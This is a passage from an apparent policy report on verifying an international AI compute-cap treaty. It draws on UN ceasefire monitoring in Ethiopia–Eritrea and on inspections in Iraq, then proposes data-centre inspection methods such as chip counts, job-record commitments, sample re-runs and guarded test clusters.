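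The Council had no successor in place by late November. In June the Secretary-General had offered it three options, ranging from about 1,980 to 5,525 uniformed personnel. Even under the largest, observers at fixed positions could watch only about two thirds of the Blue Line, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026). All three options would need cameras, radar or other technology for continuous coverage. An AI inspectorate could also end while it still had access, if the states that funded or governed it lost interest.

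### Ethiopia and Eritrea: from a flight ban to closure

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. They then agreed to a Temporary Security Zone on the Eritrean side and to a commission whose ruling on the border would be final. The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) monitored the zone. When the commission ruled in 2002, Ethiopia refused to accept the decision without preconditions, so Eritrea hosted the monitors without getting the border it had been promised.

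Eritrea banned all UNMEE helicopter flights in its airspace from 5 October 2005, without explanation (United Nations, *Secretary-General Calls on Eritrea to Reverse Flight Restrictions on UN Mission*, 2005). Two weeks later, the head of UN peacekeeping said the mission had lost surveillance of more than half of the 1,000 km border (United Nations, *Press Conference in Ethiopia/Eritrea by Peacekeeping Under-Secretary-General*, 2005).

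The ban also affected monitoring on the ground, because without helicopters to evacuate the sick and wounded, the mission could not safely keep people in remote places. It gave up 18 of its 40 observation posts and deployment sites. Eritrea also prohibited night patrols and restricted many other patrols to the main roads. By the end of the year UNMEE faced 10 to 12 restrictions a day and could monitor only 40 per cent of its area, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2006). In December Eritrea told all staff from the United States, Canada and Europe, including Russia, to leave within ten days.

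The other side soon moved into one of the gaps in monitoring. Ethiopian troops occupied a hilltop called Peak 885 on 18 November 2005, the day after UNMEE left it. They withdrew five days later, after the mission protested.

UNMEE could verify a large withdrawal on Ethiopia's side of the border because Ethiopia was still cooperating there. Ethiopia gave the mission its withdrawal plan, which UNMEE checked against its own records. Patrols confirmed that the units were at their forward positions, watched them leave and, where possible, saw them arrive at their new locations. The patrols then returned to the empty positions to check that nobody had moved back in. On 23 December the mission confirmed that eight divisions had withdrawn.

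UNMEE's conclusions about the Eritrean side were much weaker. Observers counted between 80 and 150 armed people at each of 15 to 17 places inside the zone. Eritrea said these people were militia doing farm work, but they refused to show identity cards, and UNMEE suspected that some were regular soldiers. It found no evidence of tanks, artillery or large concentrations of troops, but this finding was less reliable than it would have been a few months earlier because the mission could no longer visit most of the area.

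The Secretary-General suggested that the Security Council consider whether one party was already withdrawing at least some of its cooperation. His options included keeping the mission as it was, moving its headquarters to Ethiopia, turning it into a smaller observer mission or withdrawing it altogether. Staying might give diplomacy more time, but it would also mean accepting the restrictions and might encourage more of them. UNMEE stayed for another two years. Eritrea cut off the mission's diesel supplies from December 2007, and the mission began to leave Eritrea in February 2008.

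Both countries then rejected every proposal for a smaller UN presence. Eritrea's president wrote that the UN could not have legal authority to legitimise occupation, according to Security Council Report's *Ethiopia/Eritrea*. The Council ended the mission on 31 July 2008, almost 34 months after the helicopter ban, leaving the UN with no observers on either side of the border. Belgium's ambassador, who had sponsored the resolution, blamed Eritrea for driving the mission out of the zone and Ethiopia for refusing to implement the border ruling. He said the mission was ending "because it has become impossible" to carry out its mandate (United Nations, 2008).

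### Access rules for an AI agreement

The same three failures could occur at data centres. The examples below are inferences from the ceasefire cases.

| Failure | Example under an AI agreement | What monitors could still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Access never granted | A state exempts its military data centres | Approximate size and power use from outside; how many chips are missing from the civilian total |
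| Access obstructed | An owner admits inspectors to the offices but not to one computer hall | What the open halls contain; when, where and for how long the owner refused |
| Consent withdrawn | A state expels inspectors and disconnects their meters | The last confirmed number of chips, and any large new construction visible to satellites |

A state that exempts some sites should at least have to list them, so that everyone knows how large the gap in monitoring is. Withdrawing consent is particularly damaging because what inspectors already know goes out of date. Inspectors who left a site with 10,000 chips would not know six months later whether the owner had doubled that number or moved half of them elsewhere.

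Lebanon shows why the host state would have to bind private owners as well as itself. Because companies rent chips to one another, two or more businesses could have legal grounds to object to a single visit. Governments could make access for inspectors a condition of a data centre's operating licence, and require cloud providers to write it into their contracts. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model, because it obliges governments to apply its rules by law to people and companies, but lets them take account of constitutional protections for property and against searches. In the United States, officials can seek a warrant if a chemical company refuses to admit inspectors. An AI agreement would need a deadline for that process, because a contested warrant could take longer than a training run.

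An AI inspectorate should report every refusal of access. UN missions already do this to some extent. UNMEE counted its daily restrictions, and UNDOF reported six in the autumn of 2025. For a data centre, the record could include the time of the request, the part of the building, the reason for refusing and the length of the delay. A refusal would not prove a breach of the compute cap, since owners have legitimate secrets to protect and inspectors sometimes ask for too much. However, if the inspectorate reports that it found no violations, it should also have to report how much it was unable to see. UNMEE's figure of 40 per cent is a good example of such reporting. An AI inspectorate could publish the share of declared chips that it had been able to check in the previous three months.

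The parties would also need to agree in advance on what happens when a state withdraws its consent. In the UNMEE case, the Security Council condemned Eritrea's restrictions and demanded that it lift them, but there was no set threshold for when obstruction counted as withdrawal. An AI agreement could set one, such as a number of refusals within a month or a meter disconnected for more than a few days. Once a state crossed it, suppliers might have to suspend chip deliveries, or the other parties might be free to suspend their own commitments. The second option would be risky, because one state's withdrawal could then start a general race to train larger models.

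A notice period would help only if inspections continued during it. States can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. In that time, the 10 megawatt site in the earlier power calculation could complete a run more than twice the size of the illustrative cap.

### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice, requested by one party because it suspects another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request one at any site in another member state, whether the government or a company owns it. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority of its members to do so. The suspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border, and must let them inside the site's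 perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. It may protect unrelated secrets during the visit.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have historically avoided formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, but they do not give examples. States may also hold back because an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or face a challenge in return. All of these reasons would apply to AI, where the most likely targets would include great powers.

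The chemical timetable would also be slow for computing. In 108 hours, the 10,000-chip data centre in the compute-cap example could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or 16 per cent of the cap. More importantly, the operator could in that time stop a prohibited run, copy the model to another site and delete the records, which are probably easier to remove than traces of a chemical weapon.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering inspections automatically to get around states' reluctance to accuse one another. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that operators provided voluntarily. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection without any state having to request one. Inspectors would also routinely visit the largest sites, and states could still request inspections.

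This would move the political argument earlier. States would have to negotiate what counts as an anomaly before they knew whom the definition would implicate, which should make agreement easier. Politics would still play a part, because any state with a say over the thresholds would have reason to set them high. Operators could also learn to stay just below them.

False alarms would be another difficulty. If monitors tested 75 data centres once a day with a method that had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they would get about 270 false alarms a year, too many to answer each with a surprise visit. It might be more practical to ask the operator for an explanation first, and to send inspectors if the explanation was inadequate or if a second source, such as chip records, supported the alarm.

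Triggering an inspection also does not guarantee access. UNMEE carried out challenge inspections without waiting for Ethiopia to accuse Eritrea, and Eritrean militia blocked them at several locations. The monitoring network for an AI agreement would have a similar weakness, since a state could cut off its data as easily as Eritrea grounded UNMEE's helicopters. The agreement should therefore treat a missing data feed as an anomaly in its own right.

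### Consent as a weakness and as a source of access

Critics of consent-based monitoring can point out that a party has the strongest reason to refuse access when it has something to hide. Eritrea reduced what UNMEE could observe just when troops were moving on both sides of the border. The need for consent also gives a party leverage over a mission without expelling it. The party can close one road, delay one convoy or object to monitors of one nationality, and each restriction may seem too small to justify ending the mission.

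Monitors get much of their information through cooperation. UNMEE could follow eight Ethiopian divisions because Ethiopia told it where they were and when they would move. Data centre inspectors would depend even more on the centres' operators, who know which records exist and how the machines are connected. A team that forced its way in might find the chips but be unable to tell what they had been used for.

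Force has not been a reliable substitute for consent. UNIFIL had thousands of armed troops but still had to ask the Lebanese army to open the firing ranges. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq, but only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Council could not do the same to the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because both can veto its resolutions.

The drafters of an AI agreement would therefore do better to ensure that states lose something by withdrawing consent than to seek ways to monitor without it. Reciprocal inspections might help, because a state that expelled AI inspectors could also lose its assurance about its rivals' data centres. Eritrea, by contrast, hosted the whole security zone and lost little by obstructing the monitors. Reciprocity would not be enough by itself, since inspections on the Golan were also reciprocal and stopped on both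 sides at once.

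## What did UN inspectors in Iraq learn about monitoring civilian industry?

The missions described so far mostly monitored soldiers, but in Iraq, UN inspectors spent years monitoring pesticide plants, vaccine laboratories and breweries. Their work is probably the closest UN precedent for inspecting data centres. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and to let the UN check that it was not rebuilding them.

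The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Much of the equipment Iraq could use to make new weapons also had civilian or permitted military uses. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker told RFE/RL that equipment that makes a foot-and-mouth vaccine could also make anthrax. Iraq could legally develop a missile with a range of 149 km but not 151 km, although no technical boundary separates the two. UNSCOM therefore had to monitor how Iraq used equipment it was entitled to own.

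### How the monitoring system worked

Iraq rejected the Council's monitoring plan for two years and accepted it in November 1993. UNSCOM then built a system of overlapping checks because, as it wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), "no one of these elements on its own would suffice". Most of the figures below come from UNSCOM's final account, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

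The system started with declarations, in which Iraq had to list its dual-use sites, equipment and activities every six months. The missile declarations alone ran to about 1,000 pages each time. Some biological sites also reported monthly on details such as staff numbers, electricity and water use, and laboratory animals, so that inspectors could spot changes.

Inspectors then made a baseline visit to each site. They recorded what it could produce and wrote a protocol covering how often to return, what to examine and whether a camera would help. By early 1995 they had done this at 32 missile facilities and 57 chemical sites, and had also assessed 17 universities, colleges and research institutions. The workload rose once Iraq accepted the plan. UNSCOM carried out 44 inspections of all kinds in the 30 months to November 1993, and conducted or began another 29 in the next ten months (United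 Nations, 1994).

Inspectors put bar-coded tags on important machines, designed to reveal tampering. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment, and UNSCOM sometimes refused permission because the equipment, once rearranged, could have produced weapons without any modification.

Cameras monitored some of the tagged machines continuously. The missile team identified about 50 points in production that critical parts of any missile had to pass through, such as the machine that shapes combustion chambers, and placed cameras at most of them. Automatic samplers collected air at chemical plants, and inspectors took the samples away for analysis every four weeks. Each sampler had a camera beside it to detect tampering. UNSCOM also recorded electricity use at some sites, much as researchers now propose to do at data centres.

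An American U-2 spy plane photographed Iraq for UNSCOM from August 1991, and helicopters joined it in 1992. UNSCOM used both to look for changes at known sites, and also used the U-2 to photograph places that Iraq had not declared. The helicopters were no use for planning surprise visits, because Iraq insisted on knowing about 12 hours in advance which area they would fly over.

From 1996, Iraq and the exporting country both had to report sales of listed dual-use items. UNSCOM had the right to destroy any unreported import that inspectors found and Iraq could not explain.

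A monitoring centre in Baghdad, open since August 1994, connected these activities. It had up to 100 staff in 1998, a chemical laboratory and a control room that received pictures from many of the cameras. Resident teams set out from there on inspections, which were usually unannounced. The missile team alone carried out about 350 a year.

| | Missiles | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | About 80 | About 166 | More than 250 |
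| Cameras | 74 at 15 sites | 30 at 7 sites | At some sites, as a secondary tool |
| Air samplers | None | 23 at 15 sites | None |
| Tagged dual-use equipment | 38 items | 833 items | 1,334 items |
| Resident team | 5 to 7 | 12 to 14 | 8 to 10 |

Some sites were on more than one list, and UNSCOM's database held just over 300 different sites. UNSCOM's budget was about $35 million a year, not counting the U-2 surveillance plane and much other help from governments. Epoch AI's directory covered only 75 large data centres, so the number of sites would not be the main obstacle for an AI inspectorate.

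UNSCOM was confident that it could monitor declared missile work and would notice if Iraq produced enough banned missiles for a significant force. But it acknowledged that it could not rely on detecting design work or a few prototypes, even at sites it inspected regularly, because staff could remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. It also could not trace funding or see what Iraq was doing abroad.

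### Concealment and the disclosures of 1995

Iraq obstructed the search for its old weapons from the beginning. *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that Iraqis fired shots in June 1991 to stop inspectors photographing trucks carrying nuclear equipment, and held a team in a parking lot for four days that September. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had failed to declare more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles, and said it had destroyed them without telling the inspectors. In doing so, it also destroyed much of the evidence that could have supported its later claims to have disarmed.

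In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Council that it had essentially finished accounting for the facilities, equipment and materials of the old missile programmes. It also expected its chemical monitoring, combined with import controls, to prevent Iraq from resuming production. It was much less satisfied about biological weapons, because Iraq could not account for all the materials it had bought, and UNSCOM suspected that some had been used to make weapons.

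In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq then took the inspectors to a store of documents at Kamel's chicken farm. It acknowledged a larger biological programme, more work on the nerve agent VX and a deliberate effort to hide weapons and papers from the inspectors. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions based on Iraq's earlier declarations. Some forbidden work had continued while UNSCOM was monitoring Iraq.

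The disclosures made UNSCOM more intrusive. It questioned scientists, searched computers and investigated the people who had organised the concealment. In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, most belonging to the Special Republican Guard or to intelligence and security agencies. Iraq understandably saw these visits as a threat to the government's security, though it also had a record of using those organisations to hide things. In November Iraq expelled the American inspectors.

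Iraq also refused to open sites that it called presidential. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad that opened eight of them, on condition that senior diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The agreement soon broke down, as the Washington Institute recounts. In August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had disarmed. Iraq stopped cooperating on 31 October. Cooperation resumed briefly, but UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors on 16 December, and American and British bombing began the same day.

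### The evidence of spying

Iraq had long claimed that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for its enemies. In early 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The accounts differed on how much UNSCOM's leaders had known. UNSCOM itself had reason to monitor Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, but that purpose did not include collecting military intelligence for one government.

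UNSCOM's structure had made such a problem likely. In 1998 its headquarters had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan from governments. The United States flew the U-2 surveillance plane. National laboratories analysed samples without sharing them with Iraq, and Iraq disputed several of the results. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American influence, but does not examine the newspapers' allegations.

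In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed nearly all its inspectors on UN contracts and bought most of its own equipment. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence through a single office, but UNMOVIC was not to send any back.

### The return in 2002 and what the Iraq Survey Group found

Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years before letting UNMOVIC in in November 2002, when American forces were already gathering nearby. The inspectors made hundreds of visits in their first two months. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they found that Iraq's new Al Samoud-2 missile could exceed the 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision in March 2003.

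Most observers thought Iraq was making the visits run smoothly without cooperating on substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The inspectors left on 18 March because an invasion was imminent. Boese's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* reports that a day later, UNMOVIC and the IAEA gave the Security Council their plans for the remaining work.

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without the government's permission. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found old chemical munitions but no new stockpile, and no biological weapons programme after the mid-1990s. However, it found work on missiles that would have exceeded the range limit.

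These findings suggest that the inspectors had achieved much, but they also show how badly governments can misread an unresolved question. In January 1999 UNSCOM still could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Iraq said it had lost, or verify the destruction of about 500 aerial bombs. Its concern was reasonable, because a dozen similar shells recovered in 1997 and 1998 contained mustard agent still 94 to 97 per cent pure. UNSCOM had generally said that it could not verify Iraq's account, but some governments treated this as evidence that the weapons existed. Most of the gaps probably resulted from secret destruction and poor or missing records.

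The Iraq Survey Group also judged that Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. UN monitoring may even have made it easier for Iraq to resume making weapons, because it had led Iraq to set up a national system for tracking dual-use equipment. The government could have used that system to reassign machines quickly. Similarly, a national register of AI chips would help inspectors, but a government could also use it to find chips to requisition.

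### Comparing declarations with other records

UNSCOM learned most from Iraq's declarations when it could compare them with something else. For weapons it used a material balance, which works like a bank statement:

weapons remaining = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons destroyed

An error in any figure changes the number of weapons left to account for. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, there were about 6,000 more bombs to account for. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not give it back.

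The same method worked for ingredients. By April 1995 Iraq had admitted making only 260 kg of VX, but UNSCOM calculated that the ingredients it could not account for were enough to make at least 200 tonnes. In 1996, after UNSCOM had uncovered evidence of a larger programme, Iraq raised its declared production to 3.9 tonnes, 15 times the earlier figure, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). The calculation had correctly indicated that Iraq's declaration was wrong, but 200 tonnes was probably far more VX than Iraq had made, since the missing ingredients had not necessarily been turned into weapons.

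Inspectors could apply this lesson to AI by comparing declared chips with sales records, and by comparing the computation a data centre performed with the computation its operator could account for. The 10,000-chip data centre in the compute-cap example could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If its meters showed that the chips had been busy throughout, but the operator's job records accounted for only 2 × 10^25 operations, the missing 1.1 × 10^25 would be enough for a run above the cap. The calculation would be only as accurate as the measurement of how heavily the chips had been used.

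To avoid repeating one of Iraq's worst mistakes, an AI agreement could also require inspectors to witness the disposal of chips and companies to keep job records for a minimum period. A company that scrapped 5,000 chips in private might have no way to prove it. Inspectors could not draw up a comparable material balance for finished models, because an operator can copy a file without using up any material.

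### Observing dual-use sites continuously

Inspectors can confirm with an occasional visit that a tank is outside a prohibited zone, but they learn much less that way about a chemical reactor that makes pesticide today and could make something else next week. UNSCOM's chemical team needed about two months to visit all its sites, and sites in the north and south had several hours' warning because the inspectors had to drive from Baghdad.

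Inspections every two months would be too slow for the compute cap, because an operator could start and finish the 29-day run in the earlier example between visits. An operator can also switch a data centre from permitted to prohibited work by changing its software, whereas a chemical plant would usually need new pipework or equipment that inspectors might notice. The case for continuous observation is therefore stronger for AI than it was in Iraq.

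Data centres may be easier to observe continuously, because they already record much of what their machines do, but the Iraqi experience suggests that sensors cannot replace inspectors. Cameras could show that a fermenter was running but not what was growing in it, much as a power meter cannot show what a model is for. UNSCOM described its remote monitoring as useful only in combination with the rest of its monitoring work.

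The inspectors also had to understand the sites they visited. Most chemical inspectors served for three months and needed about two of them to become familiar with Iraq's industry. AI inspectors would need longer postings, particularly if operators changed their hardware and software every few months.

Once monitors leave, a site soon becomes hard to judge from outside. After the invasion, UNMOVIC examined satellite images of 109 sites that had held about 7,900 items of dual-use equipment and material. It could see which buildings were damaged, but it could not determine what remained inside those still standing (UNMOVIC, 2005).

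### Proving that something is absent

Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about who had to prove what. In response to Iraq's demand of August 1998, UNSCOM said that the resolutions required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify. Iraq controlled the most important information, so making the inspectors prove that weapons existed would have carried a high risk of serious error. This argument was strong, especially after four years of false declarations. But UNSCOM's position left Iraq with no clear way to finish, because each new document could raise more questions.

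UNMOVIC later concluded that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." An expert study for the United Nations (2007) likewise acknowledged that some violations involving dual-use items may be impossible to detect or confirm as illicit.

Proving absence would be at least as difficult for AI. The chips for a small training run fit into a few shipping containers, and a prohibited model can be stored on ordinary drives. No inspectorate could honestly certify that a country had neither. It could perhaps make narrower statements, such as that it had found no undeclared site above 10 megawatts. UNSCOM's assessment of its missile monitoring was useful because it was similarly specific. UNSCOM expected to detect large-scale production but not design work.

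The agreement should specify in advance what evidence would settle a question. It could also limit how far back inspectors may look. UNSCOM spent much of its effort reconstructing what Iraq had done in the 1980s, partly because it could not design good monitoring without knowing what Iraq had learned to make. An AI inspectorate would need that history less. It could count the chips that exist when the agreement starts and leave most earlier training runs alone, although its records would then omit dangerous models trained before that date.

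Governments would still have to decide what to do about a discrepancy that nobody could explain. A shortage of 500 chips might mean theft, bad bookkeeping or a secret data centre. The Iraqi case is a warning against concluding that a secret data centre exists just because inspectors have not ruled it out.

### What suspicion of spying does to access

Iraq had been deceiving inspectors since 1991, well before the eavesdropping described in the newspaper reports, so spying does not explain why the deception started. But the suspicion of spying gave Iraq a respectable reason for refusing access and made it harder for members of the Security Council to agree on how to respond. UNMOVIC concluded that an inspection agency must be independent and must also be seen as independent.

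It is difficult for inspectors to be independent of governments when they need their help. UNSCOM could not have chosen many of its sites without intelligence from member states, and governments employed most of the people who understood missiles or chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's rules were a sensible response, but inspectors still depended on governments. In 2002 and 2003 there were allegations that governments had not given the inspectors all the intelligence they could have used.

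An AI inspectorate would face stronger suspicions than the UN inspectors in Iraq did. Many of its potential experts have worked for the companies it would inspect, or for their rivals. The information inside a data centre could be worth billions to a competitor or help an attacker steal a model. Chinese and American officials might reasonably suspect inspectors from the other country of spying. Technical methods that reveal only the answer to an agreed question could reduce the risk, but states would have to trust the equipment as well as the inspectors.

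An AI inspectorate could start from UNMOVIC's changes by employing its own staff, owning its instruments and accepting intelligence without giving any in return. It should also let the inspected state keep a duplicate of any sample or recording, which would have made some of Iraq's objections to UNSCOM's laboratory results easier to resolve. Having an independent body investigate spying allegations would also help, because inspectors cannot convincingly clear themselves.

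### Powers that an AI inspectorate would not have

The largest difference from AI is that Iraq had lost a war, and no leading AI state is in a similar position. Iraq was under severe economic sanctions, and the Security Council had imposed the inspections under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere without notice, copy any record and interview any employee. UNMOVIC itself thought these powers were unlikely to be a model for future inspections.

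An AI inspectorate therefore probably could not copy the whole Iraqi system. A voluntary treaty could include tags, cameras, unannounced visits and import reports, but states would have to negotiate each one. They would probably not agree to let inspectors search any building or computer in their countries.

Even with such broad powers, UNSCOM could not coerce Iraq into volunteering accurate information, and Iraq came to believe that sanctions would continue however much it cooperated. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. Those inspections went ahead without incident, and the inspectors accepted the declarations. An AI treaty would also be voluntary, but South Africa and Libya had decided to give up their weapons programmes, whereas the leading AI states would still be building data centres and competing with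 one another during inspections.

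## What would inspectors need to check inside a data centre?

Suppose inspectors visit a registered hall, one large room of computers, whose operator has declared 10,000 AI chips. The country has accepted the cap of 10^25 operations from the earlier examples. The inspectors need to check whether the hall holds 10,000 chips, whether the number has changed since the last visit, and what the chips have been doing. Existing equipment is good enough for the first two checks, but the third is much harder.

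### Counting the chips

AI servers often hold eight chips each, so the hall would contain about 1,250 servers. Inspectors could count them all, open a random sample to check the number and model of the chips inside, and compare the serial numbers with purchase records. MIRI says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if states gave them physical access.

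The count is useful only while nobody moves the chips. Arms inspectors have dealt with this problem by watching the exits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At a data centre, cameras could cover the loading doors, and seals would show whether anyone had opened the server racks. Inspectors would still have to return from time to time to check the cameras and seals.

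*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, suggests tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This would help to reveal chips that never reached a declared data centre.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in several known places, and the delays would show roughly where it was, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a well-resourced government might extract that key, so this method needs more secure chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. Such a system could also help the United States catch smuggled chips, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's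 research centre CSET, examines its cost and feasibility for that purpose.

### Checking the records of what ran

Inspectors can use an accurate chip count to calculate the most the hall could have computed in 90 days, which is about three times the cap. They could then compare the hall's work with the operator's job records, as in the balance suggested by the Iraqi case. Each record would list the job's code, data, chips and running time. Inspectors would need to verify only enough operations to show that the remainder was too small for a prohibited run. An error of 5 per cent in this hall's total would be about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the cap. The method works less well at a very large site. At one with 770,000 chips, like Colossus 2, an error of 1 per cent over 90 days would be about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the cap. Inspectors there would need either far more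 precise measurements or other evidence that no large run was hidden in the remainder.

The records also have to be reliable, because an operator could write a false history just before an inspection. Cryptographers solve this with a technique called a commitment. As each job runs, the operator sends the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its records, like the one described earlier for finished models. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but months later inspectors can ask for the records of a particular job and check that they match it.

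Operators could produce such fingerprints with present equipment, but inspectors would have to trust them to include every job. Independent recording needs a network tap, a device that copies the data travelling between computers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, June 2026) proposes fitting taps to existing data centres. They would send fingerprints to the inspectors, while the readable records stayed with the operator. The system could in principle use parts already on the market, but nobody has yet assembled and tested the whole system.

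*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related gateway device that would record all data entering or leaving a group of chips. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust, because rival governments may never agree on one. The device would help show that an operator had declared all its work and described it accurately, but it would not determine whether that work was allowed.

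Limiting the connections between chips would be a simpler way to enforce the cap in some halls. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' text questions send and receive very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests dividing a hall into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between the groups. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. At the speed assumed earlier, one isolated group would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations. But a hall wired this way could not carry out large training runs that the agreement allowed, so the method suits halls whose operators have declared that they only run finished models.

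### Re-running a sample of the work

Matching fingerprints show that the records have not changed, but the original records might have been false. Inspectors can test the records by repeating some of the work. Developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could choose two consecutive snapshots at random, load the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later one. For a finished model, they would rerun the recorded inputs and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

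Inspectors would need to check only a small part of the work. If 1 per cent of the stretches of work between snapshots were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. The sample would have to be random, and the operator would have to commit to the records before learning which stretches the inspectors chose.

Repeating a computation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same answer. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. These differences can accumulate until a model chooses a different word. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. At a May 2026 research meeting, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with this problem (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

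A successful re-run is not conclusive. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might produce records that pass the test without having done the work as declared, and they list better tests for false code and data as an unsolved research problem. Power readings from the hall provide a second check, since the electricity the chips used should match the declared jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to individual chips.

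### Checking a model without seeing it

Operators have good reason to object to these checks, because the records would include model weights, training data and customers' private messages. Arms control partly addresses this problem through managed access, in which inspectors confirm an agreed fact under rules that keep unrelated secrets hidden. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. Managed access is harder to apply in a data centre because the same computers hold the evidence and the secrets.

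One solution is a guarded room containing a small group of computers, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they know the machines run the right program. The operator controls the space around the computers, searches people on their way out, blocks radio signals and limits how much data may leave. Both sides read the test program in advance.

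The operator then brings in the model. The program checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one recorded when the model was in use, then re-runs the chosen work or carries out a safety test. Only the agreed result leaves the room, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", and the operator can see exactly what it contains. Afterwards, the two sides erase the computers' memory. The inspectors learn whether a particular model passed a particular test without seeing the model.

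Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model could help to make biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit organisation OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each party could inspect the code that would run, but none had to reveal its private data to the others.

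That demonstration depended on special hardware features. Guarded clusters, mathematical proofs and these hardware features all protect secrets to some extent, but each requires the two sides to trust something different.

| Method | How it works | What both sides must trust | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip runs an approved program in an encrypted area and signs a statement of what ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Limited protection against physical attack; impractical for the largest models |
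| Re-running in a guarded cluster | Trusted computers repeat a random sample of the work | The security of the room and computers | The evidence is statistical, and somebody has to build the cluster |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The operator supplies a mathematical proof that a stated computation gave a stated result | The mathematics and the software that applies it | Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original work |

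*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours zero-knowledge proofs because they do not require trusting anyone's hardware. These proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, although *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap considerably in two years. Confidential computing is already available on leading chips. Harack thinks it is good enough to start checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

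### Reporting the result

Inspectors could report the number of chips they counted, any changes since the last visit, the share of the hall's computing they had verified, and anything they could not explain. Unexplained findings would need careful handling, because a mismatched fingerprint might indicate cheating but might also result from a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspectors' software. Cankaya points out that an agreement could collapse if one side treated every technical error as a deliberate violation. But if faults were common, a side that was cheating could blame the mismatch on a fault.

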